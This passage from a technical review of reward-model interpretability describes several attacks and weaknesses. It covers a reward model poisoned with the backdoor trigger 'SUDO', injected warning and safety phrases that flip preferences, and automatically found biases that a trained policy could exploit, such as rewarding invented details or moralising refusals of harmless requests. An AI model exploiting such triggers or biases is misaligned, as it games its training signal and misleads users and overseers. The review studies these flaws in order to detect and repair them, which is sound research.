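With 100 pairs, the method also replaced hidden states with reconstructions, but accuracy hardly changed. Unless that run used different layers, this replacement alone probably doesn't explain the 9.2-point gain, so the specific features seem to matter.

The same table suggests that the feature selection is fragile. Sun and colleagues say that 100 pairs are enough for performance comparable to the default, but the gain on Hard comparisons was less than a sixth of the default's. Four of the ten features evidently account for most of the improvement. Using 500 Markdown and plain answers from RM-Bench produced seven of the default features and a larger Hard gain of 13.2 points, but it gave the method access to the benchmark's own text.

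### Preferences that flip after small changes

Markdown is one of many surface details that can affect a reward model's score. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for any change that reverses a model's correct ranking of two answers without altering their substance. They produced such reversals in three ways.

For paraphrases, the researchers used gradients to find the five words in each answer that the score was most sensitive to, then had GPT-4o reword them. They repeated this until the preference flipped, up to 15 times. For injected patterns, they added a warning to the end of the better answer that the response may be harmful, and an assurance to the end of the worse one that it is safe. For the backdoor, they used a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

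In each of four reward models, paraphrasing flipped 31-53% of the correct preferences on pairs from a harmlessness dataset collected by Anthropic. Injected patterns flipped 27-76%, and the trigger word flipped 92.5% in the poisoned model. Not every flip is clearly an error, because a judge might reasonably mark down an answer that ends with a statement that it is harmful or misleading.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on layer 12 of each reward model instead of borrowing them from a base model. For each pair, they averaged every feature's activation over each answer's tokens and took the absolute difference between the two answers, $\delta_j$. They call a feature unstable if this difference changes on average by more than a threshold $\tau$ when the texts change:

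$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,\delta_j(\text{original}) - \delta_j(\text{changed})\,]\,\big| > \tau$$

A small neural network could then recognise changed pairs from these differences. On the harmlessness pairs, it was right 94.6% of the time for paraphrases scored by a Skywork model. The same kind of classifier was right 50.9% of the time when it used raw hidden states. For the backdoor, the figures were 92.7% and 54.3%.

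The study attributes the advantage to the SAE's separation of stable from unstable features. The advantage could also arise because the SAE sets negative values to zero before the averaging. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so it can't add information about any single token, but this step can change what survives the averaging. Two tokens with values 1 and -1 average to 0, just like two tokens with value 0. If negative values are set to zero first, the averages are 0.5 and 0, and a classifier can tell the cases apart. The study's additional baselines apply linear methods to raw states, so they don't rule this out. Random features with the same cut-off at zero would be a better control.

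The paraphrase classifier had also partly learned GPT-4o's style. When Claude did the rewording instead, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. That is still well above chance, but the classifier only had to distinguish original texts from rewrites that had flipped the preference. Testing it on rewrites that left the preference unchanged would show whether it detects instability or just rewriting.

### Two repairs

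Feature steering is the repair closest to SteerRM. Liu, Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were in changed answers than in the originals, then reduced the top 200 to almost exactly zero during scoring. Like SteerRM, this method passes the SAE's reconstruction forward.

Residual correction leaves the hidden states alone. It adds a learned adjustment to the original score:

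$$r' = r + v \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(z) + c$$

Here $z$ contains the answer's average feature activations, LayerNorm rescales them to a standard size, and training sets the weights $v$ and the constant $c$. The training loss favours the correct ranking on changed pairs and penalises any adjustment on original pairs. The reward model stays frozen, but the addition amounts to a second reward head trained on labelled examples of the failure.

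The next table gives the percentage of harmlessness pairs that each repaired model ranked correctly. The researchers used only pairs that flipped, so the unrepaired models would score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the changed ones.

| Reward model and change | Steering, changed pairs | Steering, original pairs | Correction, changed pairs | Correction, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
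| Skywork-Llama-8B, paraphrase | 29.5 | 85.8 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, injection | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B, paraphrase | 44.0 | 76.8 | 33.3 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B, injection | 60.5 | 74.8 | 95.2 | 93.9 |
| Beaver-7B, paraphrase | 25.5 | 92.3 | 65.3 | 85.2 |
| Beaver-7B, injection | 39.3 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 86.8 |
| Poisoned-7B, paraphrase | 35.4 | 84.8 | 26.6 | 98.1 |
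| Poisoned-7B, injection | 50.4 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Poisoned-7B, backdoor | 95.1 | 95.6 | 21.3 | 97.7 |

Correction works well against injected phrases, and steering works well against the backdoor. Neither helps much with paraphrases, except for correction in Beaver. The figures also overstate steering's small effect on paraphrases. The search for a paraphrase stops as soon as the preference flips, so many of these pairs are nearly tied, and any disturbance will flip some of them back. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on the poisoned model by suppressing 200 random features.

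| Change | 200 selected features | 200 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Injection | 50.4 | 27.0 |
| Backdoor | 95.1 | 14.1 |

The selected features accounted for nearly all of the repair for the backdoor, but they were no better than random features for paraphrases. Comparing against random features gives much stronger evidence that the score depends on the selected features, and SteerRM lacks this control.

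The success of correction depends less on the SAE. The same kind of learned adjustment repaired 74.9% of injection pairs in the poisoned model when applied to raw hidden states, compared with 92.0% when applied to SAE features. Correction also partly generalises to injected phrases with entirely different wording. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it repaired 68.7% of these pairs, down from 81.3%.

Steering can seriously harm a reward model's general performance. In the Qwen-based model, it lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.6%, while correction left the score at 82.6% or higher. SteerRM zeroed ten features and this method suppresses 200, which may explain part of the difference in side effects.

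### What a developer gains from the feature list

As with a probe, scoring the contrast pairs is enough to detect the bias, but the features also show which formatting marks the network detects. One feature in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks around bold text, and another in layer 1 responds to headings and code blocks. The automatic labels were a poor guide to what the features detect. A language model had described the bold-text feature as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", and its role became clear only from the passages that activated it.

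A developer can also use those passages to spot side effects before making an edit. For example, another feature on the list responds to the dashes and asterisks that programmers use inside code comments, so zeroing it removes information about code as well as presentation.

A simpler remedy for Markdown bias is to use a short script to strip the markup from both answers before the reward model scores them. This removes the influence of formatting completely and doesn't require access to the model's internals. It fails when formatting is part of the task, such as when a user asks for a table, but so does zeroing the features. Internal edits are more useful for attributes that no script can delete, such as politeness, for which SteerRM's evidence consists of 200 comparisons.

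Finding hidden triggers is perhaps the most promising use of sparse features. In the poisoned model, Liu, Chen and colleagues traced the unstable features back to individual tokens, and "SUDO" was among the most influential. That would be very useful to a developer who had seen only inexplicable scores. But the researchers already knew that "SUDO" was the trigger, and had selected the features by comparing prompts with and without it.

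## Feature scans for biases nobody has named

Sun and colleagues needed 500 pairs of Markdown and plain answers to find their formatting features, and nobody would have thought to write such pairs for goblins. An open-ended scan ranks all of an SAE's features by their link to the reward, so it doesn't need these pairs. Several teams have done most of such a scan, but usually to find features they hoped to see, such as refusals of dangerous requests. The best examples of unexpected preferences come from an informal study of an old and fairly weak reward model.

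### The steps of a scan

Researchers begin by choosing a layer. At the last layer, they can calculate each feature's contribution to the score directly. Features in earlier layers can be easier to interpret, but later layers may change their effect on the score. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a layer three quarters of the way through the network, and Zhang and colleagues used one in the middle.

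The next step is to train an SAE on that layer or use an existing one. Training takes little compute for small models. Shi and colleagues trained SAEs and extracted features in about 15 hours on a consumer-grade graphics card, a tenth of the time they spent training reward models. SAEs are usually trained on every token, but Zhang and colleagues used only the hidden state at the end of each sentence. They reasoned that this state summarises the sentence, whereas states at other tokens mostly reflect individual words.

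They then run the reward model on a large set of preference pairs, record which features are active in each answer, and rank the features. A language model reads the passages that activate each top feature most strongly and writes a label. Finally, someone has to decide which labelled features have nothing to do with quality. For example, a penalty on web addresses might be sensible if most links in the training answers were invented, but harmful if the policy can supply real ones.

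### Four ways to rank features

The choice of ranking rule determines what the scan can find. One rule compares how active each feature is in chosen and rejected answers. A second fits a regression that predicts the score gap between two answers from the differences in their features:

$$r_A - r_B \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,\big(f_i(A) - f_i(B)\big)$$

Another option is to rank features by their alignment with the reward head, the dot product $w \cdot d_i$ introduced earlier. The last option is to remove each feature in turn and measure how much the score changes.

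A made-up example shows how these rules can give different results. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pairs of answers, each feature is either absent or active with strength 1, and the score is an exact weighted sum of the features.

| Feature | Chosen answers with it | Rejected answers with it | Weight in the score | Change in average score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 300 | 100 | 1 | -0.20 |
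| Apology | 280 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address | 50 | 50 | -2 | +0.10 |
| Rare code word | 1 | 1 | 6 | -0.006 |

Apologies don't affect the score, but they usually occur with refusals, so comparing chosen with rejected answers ranks the two almost equally. The comparison also misses the penalty that the reward model has somehow learned for web addresses, because people chose and rejected answers with links equally often. Sorting the answers by the reward model's scores would reveal this penalty but would still rank apologies too high.

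Differences between the two groups can also be too small to produce a clear shortlist. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found differences in average activation of only about 0.1, spread across many features.

Regression can separate the effect of refusals from that of apologies if some answers contain one without the other. But a dictionary may have 65,536 features, and with only a few thousand pairs, many different sets of coefficients would fit the scores perfectly. Researchers then have to add a penalty that favours small or few coefficients. When two features nearly always occur together, which of them gets the larger coefficient may then be more or less arbitrary.

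The regression's target also matters. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features of the differences between responses to predict which one people preferred. Across seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal. This method reveals biases in the labels, which a reward model may or may not learn. Fitting the same features to the reward model's score gaps as well would show which preferences are stronger in the model than in the labels, or absent from the labels altogether.

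Ranking features by their alignment with the reward head puts the rare code word first. The word barely affects the average score, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning might discover it and use it constantly. Nadaf's library therefore reports both each feature's alignment and how often it is active, so users can look for rare features with large weights as well as common ones.

Removing a feature is the most direct way to measure how much the reward depends on it, and it works at any layer because the later layers recompute their outputs. It also takes the most compute of these methods, since testing 32,000 features separately means running the reward model at least 32,000 times. Researchers usually shorten the list first with attribution patching, but they may discard a feature whose effect this approximation underestimates.

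### First attempts on tuned language models

In the earliest work in this line, from 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for traces of the reward inside small language models after training, rather than examining reward models. In one experiment, they rewarded a model with 70 million parameters for writing positive text about films. They trained SAEs on the layers that had changed most and had GPT-4 describe 50 features. It described 21 of them as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the model before training.

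The researchers noticed a flaw in this apparent sign of the reward's effect. They had recorded activations only on film reviews, so GPT-4 could not tell a feature for negative opinions in general from one for negative opinions about films.

Their paper *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) tested the idea more carefully. A learned feedback pattern is an activation pattern that a model acquires during RLHF and that helps it earn reward. The team used a reward they knew exactly, the sum of the sentiment values that people had assigned to individual words, such as 3.1 for "great" and -2.5 for "bad". They then trained a regression on SAE features and checked whether its predictions recovered those values.

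The results were weak. In the best of three models, the predicted and true values had a rank correlation of 0.093, so the regression put two words in the right order about 55% of the time. The correlations for the other two models were smaller and not statistically significant. The regressions were better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting 76% to 92% right, but a language model could already tell them apart before any RLHF.

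The same doubt applies to the paper's most impressive figure, the accuracy of at least 99.8% with which classifiers recognised positive and negative examples on two other tasks. A language model had written those examples to differ in toxicity and similar qualities, so the classifiers may just have recognised toxic text. Running the classifiers on the models before training would have shown whether they had. Removing the features that GPT-4 linked to the sentiment task lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but did not lower it in the third.

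### Smith and Brinkmann's list of odd preferences

Smith and Brinkmann (2024) applied the method to an actual reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The model had about 7 billion parameters, was based on the 2021 language model GPT-J, and was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers.

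Smith selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps from about 155,000. He used attribution patching to shortlist 300 features and then removed them one at a time to measure their actual effect. When a feature looked interesting, he wrote new answers to test his interpretation of it, which makes the study more convincing than a list of labels.

One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing the feature raised the score of one chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02. In a conversation where "I don't know" was the intended reply, that reply scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. The reward model also heavily penalized web addresses, with separate features for the "https", the slashes and the ".com". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user was right also raised the score on several factual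 questions.

A reader of the post later searched the training data for two of these phrases. In pairs where only one answer contained "https://", that answer was rejected 940 times and chosen 199 times. For "I don't know", it was rejected 230 times and chosen 165 times. The reward model could therefore plausibly have learned both preferences from the labels. Counting the phrases didn't require an SAE, but the reader knew from the scan which ones to look for.

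Smith found that removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the difference in score. Features for film titles and famous people seemed to affect the reward, but he could not exploit them in new answers. His test conversations were all shorter than 100 tokens. In the comments, he said the current version of the method was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis, because he had not found all the features that mattered.

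Another limitation is that selecting the 1.3% of pairs with the largest gaps favours preferences with large effects on individual answers. A preference that adds half a point to thousands of answers rarely produces one of those gaps, but it can do a lot of damage in reinforcement learning.

### Finding safety features

SAFER applied the pipeline to how reward models judge safety. Shi and colleagues trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. Their SAE had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at a time. They trained it first on every token of a sample of general text, then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data, so that more of its features would respond to dangerous requests and the answers to them.

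They ranked features by comparing their total activation in chosen answers, $h_i^+$, with the total in rejected answers, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rare features from dominating the list. Without it, a feature that was active once in a chosen answer and never in a rejected one would get the maximum score of 1. If $C$ is 100, that feature gets 0.01, while one with totals of 300 in chosen answers and 100 in rejected ones gets 0.4.

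GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. On 500 random features, its rating matched a human's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points. Ratings for the 100 features with the largest scores, positive or negative, were concentrated near 5, while ratings for 100 random features were spread more evenly. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating. Some of these, including features for protecting personal data, avoiding stereotypes and refusing to help with crimes, were more active in chosen answers, while others, including features for insults and for hacking, were more active in rejected answers.

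Two design choices limit SAFER's usefulness for finding biases. Its formula ranks features by comparing answers that the dataset marks as chosen or rejected, without using the reward model's scores. SAFER also uses GPT-4o ratings to filter out features that separate chosen from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety, and those features would be the most relevant to someone looking for unwanted preferences.

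### Flipping 500 labels

Shi and colleagues tested their features by changing the training data. For each pair, they added up the activations of the safe features in an answer, subtracted those of the unsafe features, and called the result $\Phi$. With $T$ as the number of tokens in an answer, the pair's score is

$$\frac{\Phi(\text{chosen})}{T_{\text{chosen}}} - \frac{\Phi(\text{rejected})}{T_{\text{rejected}}}$$

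A high score means the chosen answer looks much safer than the rejected one. They swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained a new reward model on the altered data, and measured its accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. For comparison, they did the same with random pairs and with the pairs that had the largest gap in reward. The table shows the results for the smaller model, in percent.

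| Labels swapped | Chosen by features: safety | Chat | Chosen by reward gap: safety | Chat | Random: safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 79.6 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 82.0 | 63.7 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Swapping about 500 of 102,000 labels lowered safety accuracy by 9 points and left chat accuracy almost unchanged. In the larger model, swapping 5% of labels lowered safety accuracy from 94.9% to 75.1% and slightly raised chat accuracy. Swaps based on GPT-4o mini's scores of the pairs, rather than on features, had almost no effect on safety accuracy, even at 5%, but lowered chat accuracy to 76.8%.

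These effects are large and specific, and would worry anyone who trains on preference data from untrusted sources. They show that the features can identify the pairs from which a reward model learns to prefer safe answers, but not that the finished model's score depends on those features. Any feature that reliably accompanies refusals would pick out much the same pairs. A search for stock refusal phrases might also do well, but Shi and colleagues did not try one.

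The opposite experiment removed the lowest-scoring pairs, where the labels seemed to favour the less safe answer. In one such pair, the chosen answer gives advice on using someone's personal information without being caught, and the rejected answer recommends against it. Removing 4% of the data raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one.

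That improvement is much less certain. Removing random pairs from the smaller model's data gave results between 91.2% and 93.0%, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. The paper also gives two figures for removing 8% of the larger model's data, 95.95% and 94.83%, and the lower one would mean no improvement.

The only direct test of the score is in an appendix. Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one refusal-related feature by five while the reward model scored 20 pairs about safety and 20 ordinary ones. The chosen answers gained 1.04 points on average in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the others. This is evidence that the score depends on the feature. The contrast between the two groups is less informative, since multiplying an inactive feature by five leaves it at zero. They also didn't compare the feature with others.

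### A reward model with readable weights

Zhang and colleagues' SARM architecture makes the ranking easier. Its head takes SAE features directly as input, so anyone can look up a feature's weight instead of estimating its effect by regression or removal.

GPT-4o labelled the features based on what activated them. Features for offensive language and harmful advice had weights of -0.00083 and -0.00088, and one for "ethical considerations" had a weight of 0.00071. The signs of these weights are reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues present them as examples of features that match human preferences. A systematic audit would check every feature with a large contribution, including those with no sensible connection to quality.

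The architecture did not make the scores less accurate. The largest version of SARM, cut from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for Skywork's full-size 8-billion-parameter model and 72.3% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Two versions cut from a 3-billion-parameter network scored 62.5% and 64.2%. Some newer reward models, including the larger ones in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, score considerably higher than SARM.

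High accuracy does not show that the features mean what their labels suggest. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4%. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a small reward head that uses 256 SAE directions. Half of the directions belonged to features that were active more often in preferred answers, and half to features that were active more often in rejected ones. Choosing the features with the largest differences in each group gave 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets, while random directions gave 88% to 93%.

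To test whether they could control the score by changing the weights, Zhang and colleagues used SAFER's formula to find the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Answers without the feature necessarily keep their old scores, so this result shows that the feature was rarely active outside the good safety answers. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the change made the reward model better at ranking answers.

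SARM cannot scan an existing reward model because it requires training a new one, which may have different biases.

### Biases in the missing part

An SAE can reconstruct a hidden state closely and still miss much of what determines the score. Suppose the hidden state has length 100 and the reconstruction error has length 20, so the error has only 4% of the hidden state's squared length. If $w$ has length 1 and its cosine with the error is 0.1, the reconstructed score is wrong by 2 points. Nadaf measured average gaps between 4.5 and 9.4 points in Skywork-Reward, so a 2-point error could easily hide a bias there.

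At the last layer, researchers can measure how much of the score gap between two answers the features fail to explain by calculating $w \cdot (h - \hat{h})$ for each answer and subtracting one result from the other. Researchers who find no suspicious features in a scan should report this number too. At earlier layers, they have to run the reconstruction through the rest of the network to measure its effect on the score.

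Smith and Brinkmann found that their SAEs reconstructed the hidden states poorly in the later layers, where the features were also harder to interpret. They suggest that a reward model's late hidden states may not be sums of a few features. This is a problem because the connection to the score is simplest in those layers. Training the SAE to preserve the score, as Beigi and colleagues did, reduces the error along $w$ but doesn't make the features easier to understand.

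### One bias, twenty-two features

A dictionary may split one human concept across several features. Beigi and colleagues found 22 features behind a preference for long answers. GPT-4o's labels for them fell into four groups: eight features for wordy elaboration, six for repeating earlier points, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. They also found 19 features for excessive caution, including refusal formulas, hedges and safety phrases.

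Splitting a strong bias across many features can push it far down the list. If length adds 1.1 points through 22 equal features, each adds 0.05, and every feature worth 0.1 or more will rank above all of them. Beigi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with known examples of answers that exploited the bias (they suggest 100 to 500), but an open-ended scan has no such examples.

Splitting also makes removal tests misleading. Smith and Brinkmann removed one feature for repeated text from their reward model, but much of the penalty on repetition remained. The gap between several of the test answers closed only when they also removed another feature, which responded to punctuation after repeated text. The two features' directions had a cosine of just 0.14, so searching for similar directions would not have reliably paired them. Features for different parts of a web address, by contrast,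 pointed in very similar directions.

Someone could group features that tend to be active in the same answers and rank the groups instead. That might reveal a length bias, but it would also merge refusals with apologies, which the ranking was supposed to separate.

### Lists that depend on the dictionary

Because two SAEs trained on the same layer can produce different dictionaries, Marks and colleagues trained two of different sizes and kept only features that appeared in both. This reduces the chance of interpreting an accident of training. It could also remove a real feature that only the larger dictionary had room for, and two SAEs trained on the same text will tend to miss the same features. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from small artificial examples that SAEs can learn combinations of features as if they were single ones.

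The later studies varied the dictionary but compared only the final results. Zhang and colleagues changed its size by a factor of four in a smaller version of SARM, and accuracy stayed between 62.5% and 63.9%, so accuracy is almost no help in deciding which dictionary to trust. The choice of dictionary made more difference in SAFER. Swapping 5% of the labels reduced safety accuracy to 65.0% with 8,192 features, 71.8% with 16,384 and 68.4% with 32,768. Safety accuracy was 80.1% using layer 4 instead of layer 12, and 63.4% using layer 16.

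None of these tests measures how many of the top features would reappear in a second scan. That matters more for an audit, because a developer who finds a suspicious feature in one dictionary and nothing like it in another will not know which result to believe. Repeating the scan with several dictionaries would also help filter out chance findings, which are inevitable among 16,000 candidates.

BiasReducer's encoder avoids some of this uncertainty. For example, Liu and colleagues use lengthened and shortened versions of answers to set the direction of the length entry. But this only works for attributes that someone has already named.

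### When the label is wrong

A feature's label is based on the passages that activate it, so at best it describes when the feature is active. It can't explain why the feature raises or lowers the score, and some published labels don't seem to fit the evidence beside them.

SAFER's top-ranked feature has a score of 0.59, which means it is much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful and discriminatory material, but such content should be rare among the chosen answers in a safety dataset. The feature may instead respond to refusals that mention the harm involved. GPT-4o gave it the maximum rating for safety relevance, which would fit either explanation.

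Another feature has the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues count it as unsafe because it is more active in rejected answers, yet both GPT-4o and a human described it as being about avoiding harm and promoting respect. In one of their example pairs, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected answer refuses, saying this isn't a positive activity. This suggests that the feature may detect needless moralising, which would be worth knowing about in a reward model but can't be inferred from the label.

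SARM has a similar case. One passage that activates its "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line offering help with any further questions. A feature labelled "guidance and support" also responds to offers of further help, and both features have positive weights. SARM may therefore reward friendly sign-offs, a bias that neither label mentions and that an open-ended scan should find. A few passages are too little evidence to be sure, but an easy test would be to delete the closing line from some answers and score them again.

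Better labels might not solve the problem, because features that are easy to describe don't necessarily have the largest effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three text generators. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and predict which new passages would activate it. They measured usefulness by amplifying features and judging whether the generated text changed as intended.

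The rank correlation between interpretability and usefulness was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the more useful one about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most affected the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation fell to about zero. If reward models behave the same way, a scan limited to features with clear labels could miss some of the strongest influences on the score.

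## Searches that use only the scores

Smith and Brinkmann needed SAEs to notice that their reward model penalized web addresses. Other teams have searched for unexpected preferences by submitting text and looking for patterns in the scores alone. In strong, recent reward models, these searches have so far found more unexpected preferences than feature scans have. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of search on the same reward model and compared the results, so the evidence that examining a model's internals helps is indirect.

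### Proposing biases and testing them with rewrites

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias as a disagreement between the reward model and a stronger judge, for which they use Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rewrite answers to add an attribute $A$, changing as little else as possible, and calculate two averages over the resulting pairs:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{with } A) - r(\text{without } A)\big], \qquad J(A) = P(\text{judge prefers the answer with } A)$$

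The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below one half. This makes the search automatic, but it can't find a bias that the judge shares. This gap matters because many reward models learn from labels that language models produced.

The search starts from 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging, conspiracy theories and events that never happened. For each topic, a language model writes prompts, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. A second language model then reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them to this second model, so the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. This encourages the second model to look for faults in them. Its instructions also don't mention reward models, because doing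 so might have prompted it to list textbook biases.

The 64 most distinct proposals enter an evolutionary loop. In each round, the researchers measure $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ on rewritten answers and keep about 16 attributes that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge. A language model then writes four variations of each survivor. After five rounds, the search has tried 320 attributes per topic, and the researchers validate at most ten of them on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

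Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time and appears as Skywork-Llama-8B in the probe experiments above. Seventeen candidates from seven topics survived validation, and ten of them held up on a final test set for both the reward model and the judge. The 17 included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and putting three spaces between words.

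The spacing bias is the strangest. Its ancestry shows how the search got there.

| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | -0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | -0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

None of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces, so comparing high-scoring with low-scoring answers could not have revealed the preference for them. The search found it by varying an idea about typing errors, which came from a single answer with a typo. Luck also played a part, because the first two attributes lowered the reward and stayed in the search only because the filter removes a fixed share of candidates in each round. Another run might well miss the bias.

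The triple-spacing bias may not matter much in training. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, optimisation can't make an attribute more common if the starting model never shows it, and Wang and colleagues accept that a policy might never produce triple spacing.

A preference for invented details is more worrying, because language models often produce them. For questions about made-up events, the search produced an attribute that adds a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. One rewritten answer quotes a game studio denying a change that the original answer described as unverified. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they wrote their own attribute, which adds specific, plausible but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the altered answer only 16% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry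 scale, a gap of 2.52 points corresponds to preferring the fabricated version about 93% of the time.

The same method showed that some preferences appear only on certain kinds of prompts. Across a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only one of seven formatting elements, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Averaging a feature ranking over a large, varied dataset could dilute such a preference so much that the ranking would miss it.

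### How much the search misses

Wang and colleagues compared the evolutionary loop with best-of-N hypothesis generation, which proposes all 320 attributes at once and keeps the best. Best-of-N also included four variations on each of 64 initial ideas, but the language model wrote them without seeing any measurements, so the comparison mainly tests the value of feedback.

They scored each run by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for near-duplicates:

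$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1 - \max_{j<i} e_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

Here the biases are ordered from strongest to weakest, and $e_i$ is a unit vector representing the meaning of the $i$-th description. If two biases each score 1 point alone and their vectors have a dot product of 0.9, the pair scores 1.1 instead of 2. Five rounds with four variations each did best, followed by three rounds with eight variations, and the one-shot search did worst. This result is promising but preliminary, because each version ran only once and only six topics produced biases to compare.

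The recall test measures how often the search finds a bias known to be there. Wang and colleagues planted three biases: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers and using lists. They took an ordinary reward model and, without retraining it, added a bonus to its score whenever a text pattern matched. They also added random noise to stand in for everything else that affects scores. For the judge's role, they used the same model with a penalty in place of the bonus.

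Even when the noise swamped the bonus for "Sure", the language model still proposed a relevant attribute. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it doesn't only propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. But a language model that suggests an attribute when the scores contain almost no evidence for it is probably drawing on what it already knows about chatbot habits. That knowledge can help it find a familiar habit like "Sure", but won't help with one that nobody has seen before, like the goblins.

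Recall depended heavily on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers. It was highest when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and it fell as the attribute became very rare or very common. Each condition had only ten trials, so even eight successes would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. The test covers only the initial proposals. Later rounds can find attributes that are absent from the samples, as they did with triple spaces, but nobody has measured how often.

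### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by limiting answers to a single token. They took ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and used each to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produced about 128,000 scores for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma 2.

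Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based model put variants of "love" at the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highly and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. But its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals", below almost every piece of meaningless punctuation. The Gemma-based model also gave "blacks" one of its lowest scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

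The human baseline came from EloEverything, a website where volunteers have made 1.8 million comparisons between about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The rank correlation between a reward model and the volunteers averaged 0.29, which means the model and the volunteers put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the volunteers but around 6,600th on average among the models. The volunteers don't represent any wider population, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question than the models did, but these differences hardly explain a gap of 6,400 places.

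The evidence for other patterns is weaker. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and Christian and colleagues suggest that the base model's familiarity with a word carries over into its reward. After they controlled for whether words were positive or negative, the effect was significant in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" but in only two for the nearly identical question about "the best thing ever".

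One-word answers are also very different from what a chatbot writes. To search longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the small Gemma-based model, it produced an ungrammatical jumble about love and imperfection that ends with "Cheers friend!" and scores 9.7, compared with about 4.6 for the best single word. Unlike the one-word scan, which needs only the scores, this algorithm needs the model's weights because it uses gradients to choose its swaps.

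### Values inherited from the base model

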